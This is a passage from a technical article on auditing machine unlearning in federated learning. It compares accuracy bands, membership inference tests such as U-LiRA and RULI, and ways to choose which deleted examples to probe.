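Retrained models are about as far from each other as from the original model, with an L2 distance of roughly 142 in both cases. Wei and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence was also about the same in both cases, at roughly 0.1055. The cosine similarity between retrained models was close to 0, whereas it would be 1 if their parameters pointed in the same direction.

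Geometry may explain why the distances are so similar. Two lists of parameters with a cosine similarity of 0 are at right angles, so if each has a length of 100, the distance between them is √(100² + 100²), or 141.4. The measured distances are therefore about the same as those between two unrelated lists of that length. A network with random parameters of the same overall length would be roughly as close to a retrained model as the original model is, even though it had learned nothing.

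Different parameters can also produce the same behaviour. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing the model's answers, but the L2 distance between the original and the reordered parameters is still greater than zero.

### What a group average still hides

Behaviour is the better thing to compare, but a group's accuracy is still an average. In the top band of CIFAR-10, FedMemPrune's 20.27% is about 51 of 250 images, and the retrained models' 12.80% is 32. Even if both had got 32 right, they could have been different images. The unlearned model could still recognise the cat in the jumper and 31 other memorised photos, while failing on 32 that the retrained models usually get right. The owner of the cat photo would therefore learn very little from the matching averages.

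The bands are also relative, so every forget set has a top 5%, even if the model memorised nothing in it. On evenly split EMNIST, the retrained models got 47.39% of the top band right, but 98.22% of the second, 99.83% of the third and all of the fourth. Most of what retraining forgets is in the first band, although Wei and colleagues count all four as memorised. Publishing the range of scores in each band would help readers see how much there was to forget.

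Scores from three retrained models are also very rough. If 40% of retrained models would classify a photo correctly, the chance that all three get it wrong is 0.6³, or about 22%. When that happens, the photo gets the highest possible score if the original model got it right. The standard error of the three-model estimate for this photo is about 28 percentage points. Using the probability each model assigns to the correct label, instead of counting its answer as right or wrong, allows finer scores, but the models still differ by chance.

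More runs would help, but *Scalability of Memorization-Based Machine Unlearning* describes calculating memorisation scores as "a notoriously time-consuming process", and retraining a federated model is especially resource-intensive. Three runs may still be enough to put most images in roughly the right group, as long as the tester does not also use them as the standard of comparison.

### Did the sorting lower the retrained baseline?

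Suppose a forget set contains 1,000 photos, and any retrained model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. A tester retrains one model and selects the roughly 500 photos it gets wrong. That model therefore scores 0% on the selected photos, while two more retrained models would each score about 50%. If the tester averages all three, the baseline is about 33%, and a newly retrained model would appear to be 17 points away from perfect unlearning.

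The figures that Wei and colleagues publish suggest that something like this happened in many of their CIFAR-10 experiments. With data split at an alpha of 1, the retrained baseline for the top band is 15.07%, with a standard deviation of 10.66 points across the runs. The mean is 1.41 times the deviation. Three runs scoring 0, $a$ and $a$ would have

$$\text{mean} = \frac{2a}{3}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,a}{3}, \qquad \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

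The same ratio recurs in the experiments with alphas of 1 and 10 and in those that remove two, four, six and eight clients at once, so it is probably not a coincidence. Across these six experiments, it is between 1.40 and 1.42 in 21 of the 24 baselines for the top four bands. Three runs scoring $b$, $b$ and $4b$ would also produce this ratio, but there is no obvious reason for one run to repeatedly score four times as much as the others. A run that determined the ranking would score 0 on the highest-ranked images every time.

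On this reading, $a$ is about 22.6% in the top band at an alpha of 1. A newly retrained model would score about 22.6% there, 7.5 points from the published baseline, even though it had never seen the forget set. FedMemPrune's published gap of 10.60 points would shrink to about 3.1 points.

The main CIFAR-10 results, with evenly split data, fit the same explanation. The last two columns below show the accuracies implied by the published means and deviations, assuming that one run determined the ranking and the other two performed about equally.

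| Group | Published mean | Published deviation | Run used for ranking (inferred) | Other two runs, average (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 12.80 | 9.34 | 0 | 19.2 |
| 5–10% | 34.40 | 19.80 | 6.4 | 48.4 |
| 10–15% | 77.60 | 14.71 | 98.4 | 67.2 |
| 15–20% | 92.13 | 5.58 | 100 | 88.2 |
| Other 80% | 99.12 | 0.62 | 100 | 98.7 |

A retrained model gets about 10% of these images wrong. If its errors determined the ranking, nearly all of them would fall in the first two bands, which together make up 10% of the forget set. The column for the ranking run shows this pattern. The inferred accuracies also give this run an overall accuracy of 90.2%, close to the published 90.31%.

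This remains an inference from summary figures. Taken alone, this table's figures would also fit a ranking based on only two runs, with the third independent. The fair baseline for the top band would then be even higher, at around 26%. However, Wei and colleagues describe averaging over all three runs, which should have affected them equally. Their public code for ranking the images should show which retrained models it uses and whether the baseline includes the same ones.

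The pattern did not appear at an alpha of 0.1 or in Wei and colleagues' main CIFAR-100 and evenly split EMNIST results. It also did not appear when they deleted 5,000 scattered images from evenly split CIFAR-10, where the retrained models' deviations in the top four bands were all below 1 point. The bands in that experiment were the same size as in the main one, so chance differences between retrained models are unlikely to explain deviations of up to 19.80 points in the main results. Wei and colleagues may have ranked the scattered images with separate runs, or with all three runs contributing equally. Equal contributions would produce small deviations but could still make the baseline too low.

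The main results at an alpha of 0.5 probably have the same problem. Their baseline for the top band is 12.15%, with a deviation of 8.80 points, and much of that spread may come from the ranking. A second table gives the baseline for the same setting as 15.89%. All five groups have different means in the two tables but identical deviations, so at least one set of figures may contain a copying error.

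### Which conclusions survive

The large failures remain when the baseline is the inferred average of the other two runs. FedAU is still about 59 points too high in the top band of evenly split CIFAR-10, and NoT is about 17 points too high. FedAU's errors still largely cancel in the average, because the top four bands add about 5.0 points and the other 80% subtracts about 5.6. An average can therefore hide a serious failure to forget, whichever baseline is right.

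FedMemPrune looks better here than in the published results. Its gap falls from 7.47 points to 1.1 in the top band and from 16.00 to 2.0 in the second. The largest remaining gap is 3.7 points, in the third band.

Small differences between methods are less reliable, because correcting the baseline can reverse them. In a separate test on evenly split CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues tried resetting the parameters with the largest gradients on the forget set. This left accuracy in the top band at 15.20%, against 20.93% for FedMemPrune. The gradient method seems better when compared with the published baseline of 12.80%. But FedMemPrune is closer to the inferred baseline of 19.2%, at 1.7 points too high, while the gradient method forgets too much and ends up 4.0 points too low.

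### Using separate runs for sorting and comparison

The remedy is to rank the images with one set of retrained models and compare the unlearned model with a second set not used in the ranking. The second set's average estimates how a newly retrained model would perform on each band, and its spread shows how much retrained models differ.

It would also help to run the same test on one more retrained model, treating it as if it were an unlearned one. Its gaps would show what perfect unlearning looks like. With 250 images and an accuracy of about 19%, a single retrained model's accuracy would vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points, assuming that its errors on different images are independent. FedMemPrune's inferred gap of 1.1 points in the top band would then be too small to count as evidence of surviving memorisation.

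A tester with only three retrained models can rank the images with two of them, then compare the unlearned model with the third on the resulting groups. The tester repeats this with each of the other two models held out and averages the three sets of gaps. This requires no extra training. Each ranking uses only two models, so it is noisier and will put some images in the wrong group, but it never uses the model held out for comparison.

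The original model could cause a similar problem, because it also contributes to the score and the unlearned model starts from its parameters. If some images rank highly because the original model classified them correctly by luck, the unlearned model may get some of them right for the same reason. The effect should be small on CIFAR-10, where the original model classified 99.37% of one departing client's images correctly, so the ranking depended almost entirely on the retrained models. It could be larger for a model that fits its training data less closely. The tester should then also use a separately trained copy of the original model to rank the images.

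## How does a membership test judge a single example?

A membership test, also called a membership inference attack, estimates whether a model's training data included a particular example. Accuracy on a group of photos cannot show whether the model has forgotten one of them. A membership test uses the model's confidence as well as its answer, so it can detect traces of a photo that leave accuracy unchanged.

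An ordinary membership test compares examples that a model trained on with examples that it never saw. After unlearning, the model has trained on the example and the operator has then tried to undo the effect, so the comparison has to change. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, defined the adapted test as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

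1. The challenger trains a model and then unlearns part of its training data, the forget set.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks an example from the forget set. On tails, the challenger picks an example that the model never trained on.
3. The attacker receives the example and the unlearned model, and guesses how the coin landed. The attacker knows the training procedure, the unlearning procedure and the kind of data involved.

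An attacker who guesses blindly whether an example was forgotten or never seen is right half the time. If unlearning gives the same distribution of models as retraining, no attacker can do better, provided that the forgotten and never-seen examples are otherwise alike. For example, if one client's forget set contains only cats and the never-seen examples are all dogs, the attacker can tell them apart from the photos alone.

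Few real attackers would know as much as this one. Hayes and colleagues justify assuming this much knowledge by treating privacy as a worst-case property. The assumption is also realistic for an operator auditing its own model, since the operator knows both procedures.

### One rule for all photos, or one for each

A population test applies the same decision rule to every example. The strongest one Hayes and colleagues tried uses the unlearned model's outputs to fit one rule for telling half the forget set apart from an equal number of never-seen images. It then scores the rule on the other half.

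Using the same confidence threshold for every photo works poorly when some photos are much easier to classify than others. Suppose a rule flags a photo as training data whenever the model labels it correctly with more than 90% confidence. The rule would flag an easy photo of a cat on a sofa even if the model never trained on it. It would not flag a harder photo of a cat in a jumper if the model gave the correct label 60% confidence. But models that never saw the jumper photo might give that label only 10%, so 60% suggests that this model did train on it.

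A per-example test fits a separate rule to each photo. It compares the model's confidence with the confidence of reference models, some trained with that photo and some without it.

### U-LiRA step by step

Hayes and colleagues built their per-example test, U-LiRA, by adapting an existing likelihood-ratio attack to unlearning. For one example and its correct label, it works as follows:

1. Train many reference models on datasets that include the example, then use the unlearning method to remove it from each.
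2. Train an equal number of reference models without the example.
3. Record the probability $p$ that each reference model gives to the correct label, and convert it to log-odds, $\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit one normal curve, with mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$, to the log-odds from the models that unlearned the example. Fit another, with $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$, to those from the models that never trained on it.
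5. Compute the log-odds $o$ for the model under test and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)}.$$

Converting to log-odds spreads out probabilities that bunch up near 1. For example, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. A ratio above 1 favours the conclusion that the model trained on the example and then unlearned it.

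By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test between two fully known distributions can beat a cut-off on their likelihood ratio. U-LiRA only approximates this test because it reduces each model to a single number and assumes that these numbers are normally distributed.

Suppose the models that unlearned a photo have mean log-odds of 2.0, and those that never trained on it have a mean of 0.5. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The model under test gives the correct label a probability of about 92%, or log-odds of 2.4. The ratio is

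$$\Lambda = \exp\left(\frac{(2.4-0.5)^2-(2.4-2.0)^2}{2}\right) = e^{1.725} \approx 5.6.$$

The observed value is 5.6 times as likely for a model that trained on the photo and then unlearned it as for a model that never trained on it. In the coin-toss game, this makes the probability of heads 5.6/6.6, or about 85%. An attacker who initially thought that one such photo in 100 came from the forget set should raise that estimate to only about 5%.

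For the cat on the sofa, both curves might have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then 1 whatever the model's confidence, so the test cannot show whether the photo was ever in the training data. If the photo left no detectable trace before unlearning, this result is not evidence that the unlearning method worked.

The test also detects excessive forgetting. If a photo's log-odds average −2.0 in unlearned models and 0.5 in models never trained on it, an observed value of −1.8 is about 14 times as likely for an unlearned model as for a never-trained one, so the unusually low confidence indicates that the photo was deleted.

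### False alarms

In the example above, about 2.9% of models that never trained on the photo would have log-odds of 2.4 or more, so a ratio of 5.6 is weaker evidence than it may look. A tester who wants at most 1% false alarms has to set the cut-off at 2.83, and the model under test, at 2.4, falls below it. With that cut-off, the test would catch only about 20% of the models that trained on the photo and then unlearned it.

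That 20% is the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of real members the test identifies while wrongly flagging only 1% of non-members. Overall accuracy is less informative because it counts false alarms and missed members equally. With a cut-off halfway between the two curves, the test is right 77% of the time, but it also flags 23% of models that never saw the photo, which is too many for a positive result to be a fair basis for accusing an operator.

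Studies usually use one cut-off on the ratio for all examples, set so that 1% of never-seen examples exceed it. The false-alarm rate for a particular example may be higher or lower than 1%.

Testing many photos produces false alarms even when each test is strict. A test with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 50 of every 5,000 examples the model never saw. It should flag about as many of a departing client's 5,000 photos even if the model has forgotten them perfectly, so those flags wouldn't show that the operator had failed. If the test flagged 150 of the photos, about 100 of those flags would probably reflect real traces, but you couldn't tell which ones from the count alone.

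The number of false alarms also varies. If the errors were independent, its standard deviation would be about 7. But all 5,000 verdicts come from the same model, and an unusually confident model could raise the scores of many photos at once. Running the test on several retrained models would show how much the count normally varies.

A stricter cut-off reduces the problem but is hard to calibrate. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 5,000 photos to about 1%, the false-positive rate for each photo has to be one in 500,000. The cut-off in the worked example then rises from 2.83 to about 5.1. No one trains enough reference models to observe events that rare, so the tester has to assume the normal curve is still accurate far out in its tail. Choosing a few photos in advance is easier. Someone who tests only three deleted photos, each at a 1% false-positive rate, has at most about a 3%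 chance of any false alarm.

### How much population tests missed

Hayes and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on CIFAR-10. They trained 256 models on random halves of the training images, then ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per model. Each forget set contained 200 images from a single class. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method, half used as reference models and half as targets. They fitted each normal curve to 128 measurements, which were not fully independent because every trained model was the starting point for 40 unlearned ones.

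Before unlearning, both tests were more than 78% accurate. The population test's accuracy fell below 55% after unlearning with the two strongest methods. One of these, SCRUB, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's while preserving its other predictions. The other trains the model further on the retain set while encouraging it to use fewer parameters. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population test's against both methods. For example, if guessing were 50% accurate and the population test 54%, U-LiRA would be about 58% to 62% accurate.

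The population test had an advantage in this comparison because it fitted its rule to labelled outputs from the model under attack. It still ranked the unlearning methods in much the same order as U-LiRA, so a test that needs little compute may be good enough for choosing a method, although it is a poor guide to how much protection that method gives.

The results for individual images varied widely. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, Hayes and colleagues averaged U-LiRA's membership probability across 100 models that had unlearned that image. Most unlearning methods lowered the probability for most images, but every method raised it for some.

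The test result for the same image also varied from model to model. One photo had an average membership probability above 90% after unlearning, yet the test classified it as never seen in 10 of its 100 target models. The models differed only in the order in which they processed batches of data. Testing a single released model can therefore miss a photo that would usually be detected after the same unlearning method.

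Unlearning could also reduce privacy for people who had not asked for deletion. After SCRUB or the sparsity method, U-LiRA assigned a higher membership probability than before to more than half of the retained images. For NegGrad+, which raises the error on deleted data while lowering it on retained data, the share was nearly 70%. Hayes and colleagues suggest that further training on the retain set makes the model overfit it.

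They found similar problems when they fine-tuned the language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 300 planted ones, which included random strings, invented salaries and false answers. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for everything except the random strings. One method hid the random strings best after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass they were as easy to detect as before unlearning, because the model had become abnormally bad at predicting them.

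Hayes and colleagues tried dropping each string from further unlearning once its probability fell to the average for models that had never trained on it, but U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling as the model unlearned the others, probably because it was learning to assign low probability to all random strings.

### RULI separates traces of a photo from general damage

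Unlearning can change how a model treats photos that it never trained on. Suppose that retrained models give a photo average log-odds of 0.5, and that an unlearning method lowers a model's confidence in everything. Models that never saw the photo but unlearned other images then give it −0.5. If models that trained on the photo and unlearned it also give it −0.5, these averages don't show whether a model trained on the photo, even though both clearly differ from the retrained models' 0.5.

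Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, built a test called RULI that measures the two effects separately. It uses three sets of measurements for each example: from models that unlearned it, from held-out models that never trained on it but unlearned other data, and from retrained models that never trained on it and unlearned nothing. RULI then computes two likelihood ratios:

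- **Privacy leakage** compares the models that unlearned the example with the held-out models. A difference means that an attacker with only the unlearned model could learn whether the example had been in the training data.
- **Efficacy** compares the models that unlearned the example with the retrained models. A difference means that unlearning has not reproduced the effect of retraining, whether or not the example itself left a trace.

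RULI also doesn't assume that the measurements follow a normal curve. It estimates their distribution by placing a small bump at each measurement and adding the bumps together, so the result can take other shapes. Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 reference models, which gave each example about 30 measurements for each way a model could have treated it during unlearning.

An ordinary membership test was used to find 600 of the easiest CIFAR-10 images to detect and 600 of the hardest. The table gives RULI's true-positive rate for privacy leakage at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would score 1%. In the last two columns, the forget set contained both kinds of image.

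| Unlearning method | Random images | Hard-to-detect images | Easily detected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1% | 1.06% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 0% | 8.53% |
| Gradient ascent, then further training | 7% | 0% | 22.75% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 1.59% | 18.48% |

Accuracy would not have revealed the difference between SCRUB and gradient ascent, the middle two methods. On the mixed forget set, SCRUB's accuracy differed from retraining's by 7.5 percentage points and gradient ascent's by 7.75, but RULI identified more than twice as many of the easily detected images after gradient ascent as after SCRUB.

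Naderloui and colleagues also compared RULI with their own implementation of U-LiRA, averaging over ten runs. Against SCRUB, U-LiRA detected 1.13% of random images from one class and 8.6% of the easily detected images, while RULI detected 1.7% and 11.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing different images, and less from the new test. Against the sparsity method, RULI did slightly worse than U-LiRA on the easily detected images, detecting 1.4% compared with 1.6%.

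The two tests may also be more similar than Naderloui and colleagues suggest when they describe U-LiRA as comparing unlearned models with retrained ones. The algorithm that Hayes and colleagues published does make that comparison, but in their CIFAR-10 experiment they took both sets of measurements from models that had been through unlearning, which is essentially RULI's privacy comparison. Their language-model experiment did use models without any unlearning as the never-trained group, so some of U-LiRA's success there may reflect general changes caused by unlearning rather than traces of particular prompts.

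The sparsity method shows why the distinction between privacy and efficacy matters. At a 1% false-positive rate, RULI's privacy comparison identified only 1.4% of the easily detected images, but its efficacy comparison identified 23.3%. It was therefore hard to tell which images had been deleted, even though the resulting model behaved quite differently on them from a retrained one. The method also reduced accuracy on easily detected images in the retain set to 45.10%, compared with 96.19% for the retrained model.

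For a dispute about one photo, the privacy comparison is more specific because general damage to the model affects both sides of the comparison. The efficacy comparison is stricter because it requires the unlearned model to match the retrained one, but failing it does not prove that the unlearned model still retains information about the photo.

### An attack that works against perfect unlearning

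A membership test can also succeed because a deletion was effective. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) introduced TC-UMIA, an attack that sorts examples into forgotten, retained and never seen. The attacker queries the model before and after unlearning and records the probability that each version gives to the correct label. A classifier then uses either the two probabilities or their sum and difference. The probability tends to fall for forgotten examples, stay high for retained ones and start lower for never-seen ones.

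TC-UMIA is a population test because a single classifier judges all the examples. On CIFAR-100, its overall score was 79.98% when the operator had retrained from scratch. Guessing among three equally common groups would score about 33%. Someone who kept the old model could therefore often identify what the operator had deleted. This can't mean that unlearning failed, since retraining is the standard, so an audit of forgetting should not count the attack's success against the unlearning method.

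Fu and colleagues also report that unlearning made retained examples easier to identify. An older population attack recognised 80.27% of retained CIFAR-10 images as members before retraining and 90.87% or 92.87% afterwards (their two tables differ). Because this measure covers only retained examples, an attack that began flagging more images of every kind would produce the same rise. Establishing greater exposure would also require a matching false-positive rate. The per-image results from Hayes and colleagues are more direct evidence that retained data can lose privacy.

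### What federated studies report

Federated studies published in 2026 still mostly report membership test results as an average over the deleted records. In *f-fum*, Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026) used a simple attack and, for CIFAR-100, added a test from 2018 that treats a low loss as a sign of membership. Their score averages the share of deleted examples that the attack flags as members and the share of test examples that it classifies as non-members.

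In one experiment, each of ten clients deleted 2% of its CIFAR-10 images. On the membership test, the versions of Karimian and colleagues' method scored between 58.44% and 60.77%, while NoT scored 49.66%. NoT also had the lowest test accuracy, by about five points. The comparison included no retrained model, so we can't tell whether a score near 60% comes from remaining traces of the deleted images or from an ordinary difference between the two sets of images.

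Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *FedCARE*, did include retraining when they removed 10% of one client's CIFAR-10 images. The same 2018 attack scored 50.71% on the retrained model and 51.38% on the model from their own method, according to their table, though their text gives the second score as 50.38%. They treat lower scores as better, which is misleading below the retrained model's score. An attack that is wrong 60% of the time becomes right 60% of the time if the attacker reverses its guesses.

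The right target can also differ from 50%. In *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. They compared each method's AUC with that of retraining, which was 55.64% on CIFAR-10 with an alpha of 0.1 and 62.15% on CIFAR-100 with an alpha of 1.

If the members in that comparison were the deleted records, the retrained model could not have memorized them, so something else must have raised the score, such as the departing client's mix of classes or the false labels that Nguyen and Pham gave its images. On CIFAR-100, all the unlearning methods scored at least 7 points below retraining, so by the usual standard of closeness to 50%, they would all have looked better than the model they were supposed to match.

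*Split Federated Unlearning* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) covers systems in which the client runs one part of the model and the server runs the rest. It defines unlearning only for whole clients and whole classes, so it doesn't address deleting individual examples.

*Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026), a benchmark of twelve unlearning methods and sixteen medical datasets, includes a per-example test in a federated setting. A population attack stayed near chance, but a likelihood-ratio test calibrated on retrained models detected traces of a departed client's blood-cell images. Its scores included 0.572 for FedRecovery and 0.557 for FedEraser, where 0.5 is ideal. An appendix repeats the test with U-LiRA at a low false-positive rate.

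Chen and Shu also describe two methods that score 0.455 and 0.461 as matching retraining. But 0.455 is about as far from 0.5 as 0.546, which they count as evidence of remaining membership. A score consistently below 0.5 may mean that unlearning went too far.

Their results for outlining polyps in medical images show that task performance can reveal little about whether images have been forgotten. After gradient ascent, the model's overlap with the correct outlines was 0.551 on the deleted images and 0.648 on the retained images, compared with 0.557 and 0.647 for the retrained model. Judged by outline quality alone, this unlearning would have seemed nearly perfect, but the calibrated membership test still scored 0.769.

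### How an average near 50% can hide exposed people

Suppose an operator unlearns 1,000 photos, and an attacker can identify 50 of them with certainty but can only guess about the other 950. In a balanced game, with never-seen photos of each kind, the attacker's average accuracy is 52.5%, which is close to chance even though 50 people have lost their privacy completely. Averaging the results of a per-example test can hide these people too. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate shows this leak better, because a strict cut-off would still flag all 50 photos.

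Opposite errors can also cancel out. If unlearning leaves half of the deleted photos with unusually high confidence and the other half with unusually low confidence, a population test that checks only for high confidence may do no better than guessing. A per-example test could detect both halves, because it compares the model's confidence on each photo with what is normal for that photo.

Naderloui and colleagues found a gap of this kind with a larger model trained on TinyImageNet, an image dataset with 200 classes. After SCRUB unlearned random images, a population attack had an accuracy of 49.8% and detected 1.0% of the deleted images at a 1% false-positive rate, which is what guessing would achieve. RULI's accuracy was only 57.0%, but it detected 6.0% of the deleted images (15 of 250) at the same false-positive rate. These detection rates are imprecise because a 1% false-positive rate allows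 only two or three false alarms among 250 never-seen images, so one unusual image could noticeably change the cut-off.

### Why a failed attack does not prove forgetting

A membership test that reliably beats chance shows that the model treats forgotten and never-seen examples differently, but a failed test shows only that this particular attack found no difference. Karimian and colleagues note that a score near 50% in their own tests doesn't guarantee that the model has lost all information about the deleted data.

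U-LiRA itself can miss an obvious difference if its normal curves fit the data badly, as Hayes and colleagues showed with an artificial example. Suppose the log-odds for models that never trained on a photo are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds for models that unlearned it fall into two tight clusters, half near −0.5 and half near 1.5. Together, the clusters also have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1. U-LiRA therefore fits the same curve to both groups of models and gives every model a ratio of 1, even though a plot of the measurements would clearly show the two clusters.

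RULI's more flexible curves could reveal those clusters with enough measurements. But both tests measure only the model's confidence in one label for one photo, so they could miss a trace that remains in the model's internal features or appears only when someone slightly alters the photo.

A tester can at least check whether the attack detects the jumper photo before unlearning, by running the ordinary version of the test on the original model, with reference models that trained on the photo and did not unlearn it. If the test fails there, its failure on the unlearned model is not evidence of forgetting. If it detects the photo easily before unlearning but not afterwards, the operator has some evidence that unlearning removed the trace this test can detect.

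## Which examples should be probed?

Most probes should be records like the cat in the jumper, which the original model and a retrained one treat differently, rather than records like the cat on the sofa. Testers have to be selective because per-example tests take a lot of computation and each extra probe adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose 5% of a client's deleted records remain memorised, and the client tests 20 deleted records picked at random. The chance that the sample contains no memorised records is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, and in that case even a perfect test would find nothing wrong. The client would need to test 59 random records to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if only 1% of the deleted records remain memorised.

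Random probes are even weaker when the test makes errors, as real tests do. Suppose 5% of the records remain memorised, and a test catches 20% of those but wrongly flags 1% of forgotten records. Each random probe then has a 1% chance of producing a correct flag (0.05 × 0.20) and a 0.95% chance of producing a false alarm (0.95 × 0.01), so a flag is about as likely to be wrong as right. If the client instead chooses probes so that half are still memorised, these chances become 10% and 0.5%, and about 95% of flags are correct.

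Naderloui and colleagues also criticize published evaluations for using small random samples, which contain mostly safe examples. When they targeted vulnerable seven-token sequences in a language model, their test still detected up to 54% of them after unlearning, at a 1% false-positive rate.

Random probes do allow a conclusion about the whole forget set. If 60 random probes all pass a test that never misses a memorised record, the client can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the deleted records remain memorised. Random probes can also reveal damage to ordinary records, such as that caused by FedAU, which a sample of memorised records would miss.

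### What makes an example hard to unlearn

Two properties of a forget set make unlearning harder, according to Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*: how strongly the model memorised the examples, and how entangled they are with the retain set. To measure difficulty, they combined three accuracy gaps between the unlearned and retrained models into one score:

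$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}}).$$

A perfect match scores 1. Gaps of 10, 2 and 3 percentage points give 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.86.

One study ranked the training images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by memorisation score, then built forget sets from the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 with scores closest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. Most unlearning methods did worse as memorisation rose. The original model, with no unlearning, did well on the least memorised set and very poorly on the most memorised one.

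Two methods that train the model on false labels for the deleted images showed the opposite trend, doing better on highly memorised sets. This is probably because retrained models get most of those images wrong, so forcing errors brings the unlearned model closer to them. On ordinary images, forcing errors makes the unlearned model wrong more often than a retrained one. A tester who probed only memorised images would therefore rate these methods too highly. Zhao and colleagues report that random forget sets did not reveal such differences between methods.

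Entanglement measures how far the two sets overlap in the model's internal features. Let $\phi_i$ be the features of example $i$ just before the last layer, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_u$ the average features of the retain set $D_r$ and forget set $D_u$, and $\mu$ the average over all the training data. The entanglement score is

$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}(\phi_i-\mu_r)^2+\frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{j\in D_u}(\phi_j-\mu_u)^2}{\frac12\left[(\mu_r-\mu)^2+(\mu_u-\mu)^2\right]}.$$

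The entanglement score is high when the forget and retain sets are both widely spread but their centres are close together. Zhao and colleagues built CIFAR-10 forget sets with average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612, and every method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled. Performance fell most for methods that use false labels. They suggest that training the model to label a deleted cat image as a dog also changes its answers for similar cats in the retain set.

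A single photo may be highly memorised but not very entangled, or the reverse. The cat in the jumper is probably the first kind, because it is unlike other photos, and the cat on the sofa is probably the second. A memorised photo may leave a trace after deletion, whereas removing an entangled one may damage the model's answers for similar retained photos. A tester should therefore probe both memorised photos from the forget set and retained photos that resemble the deleted ones.

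Experiments on language models show a similar split. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, 2024) trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between English and German. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn sets of 512 examples, either ordinary sentence pairs or random ten-character strings. Unlearning the random strings took more steps but hardly changed translation quality, while unlearning the ordinary pairs quickly lowered it.

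Baluta and colleagues found that unlearning a sentence also affected similar sentences in the training data, but barely affected similar sentences that the model had never seen. An unseen similar example is therefore a poor substitute for the deleted one. The researchers trained only one reference model, so their results do not show how much these effects vary between training runs.

Later work still uses memorisation as a measure of difficulty. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) builds easy and hard forget sets from memorisation scores, on the reasoning that models usually learn atypical examples late in training and need more updates to do so. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) describes other signs of difficulty from a study of image classifiers, including closeness to the boundary between two classes and the number of unlearning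 steps an example needs. The paper objects that testers learn of these signs only after unlearning, so it scores difficulty beforehand from signals inside the model. Early scoring also helps an audit, because someone who chooses probes after seeing the unlearned model's answers can pick the ones that support a preferred conclusion.

### Cheap stand-ins for the memorisation score

Few clients could compute memorisation scores in full, because it takes too long. The timings in *Scalability of Memorization-Based Machine Unlearning* imply nearly five days for a small network on CIFAR-10 and almost eight months for a larger one on CIFAR-100. The paper compares six proxies for these scores that are faster to compute.

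Four of them track how quickly and reliably the model learns an example. After each pass through the training data, the tester records the model's confidence in the correct label, its highest confidence in any label, the entropy of its output (how evenly it spreads its confidence over the labels) or whether its answer is right. The tester then averages the results over training. Average confidence is high for a photo that the model learns early and low for one that it learns late, which is more likely to be memorised. Tracking the usual training loss gives much the same information, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label.

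Holdout retraining trains the finished model briefly on new data and measures how much its output for each old example changes. Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the input changes slightly, averaged over training.

The table shows how closely each proxy's ranking matched the ranking by memorisation score (1 is a perfect match). It also shows how long each proxy took to compute, as a share of the time needed to retrain one model.

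| Proxy | CIFAR-10 match | CIFAR-10 cost | CIFAR-100 match | CIFAR-100 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in correct label | 0.80 | 17% | 0.91 | 8% |
| Highest confidence in any label | 0.76 | 20% | 0.87 | 9% |
| Entropy | 0.75 | 27% | 0.80 | 12% |
| Right or wrong | 0.71 | 17% | 0.89 | 7% |
| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 16% | 0.62 | 3% |
| Loss curvature | 0.69 | 197% | 0.70 | 243% |

Average confidence is the best choice here for a client that can record it during training. Holdout retraining gives a rougher ranking but works on an already trained model. Loss curvature takes more computation than holdout retraining and ranks examples less well than confidence, so there is little reason to use it for a classifier. It may be more useful for image generators, which have no correct label to predict. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026)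 proposes loss curvature for these models, partly because it is the main term in a bound on Feldman's score.

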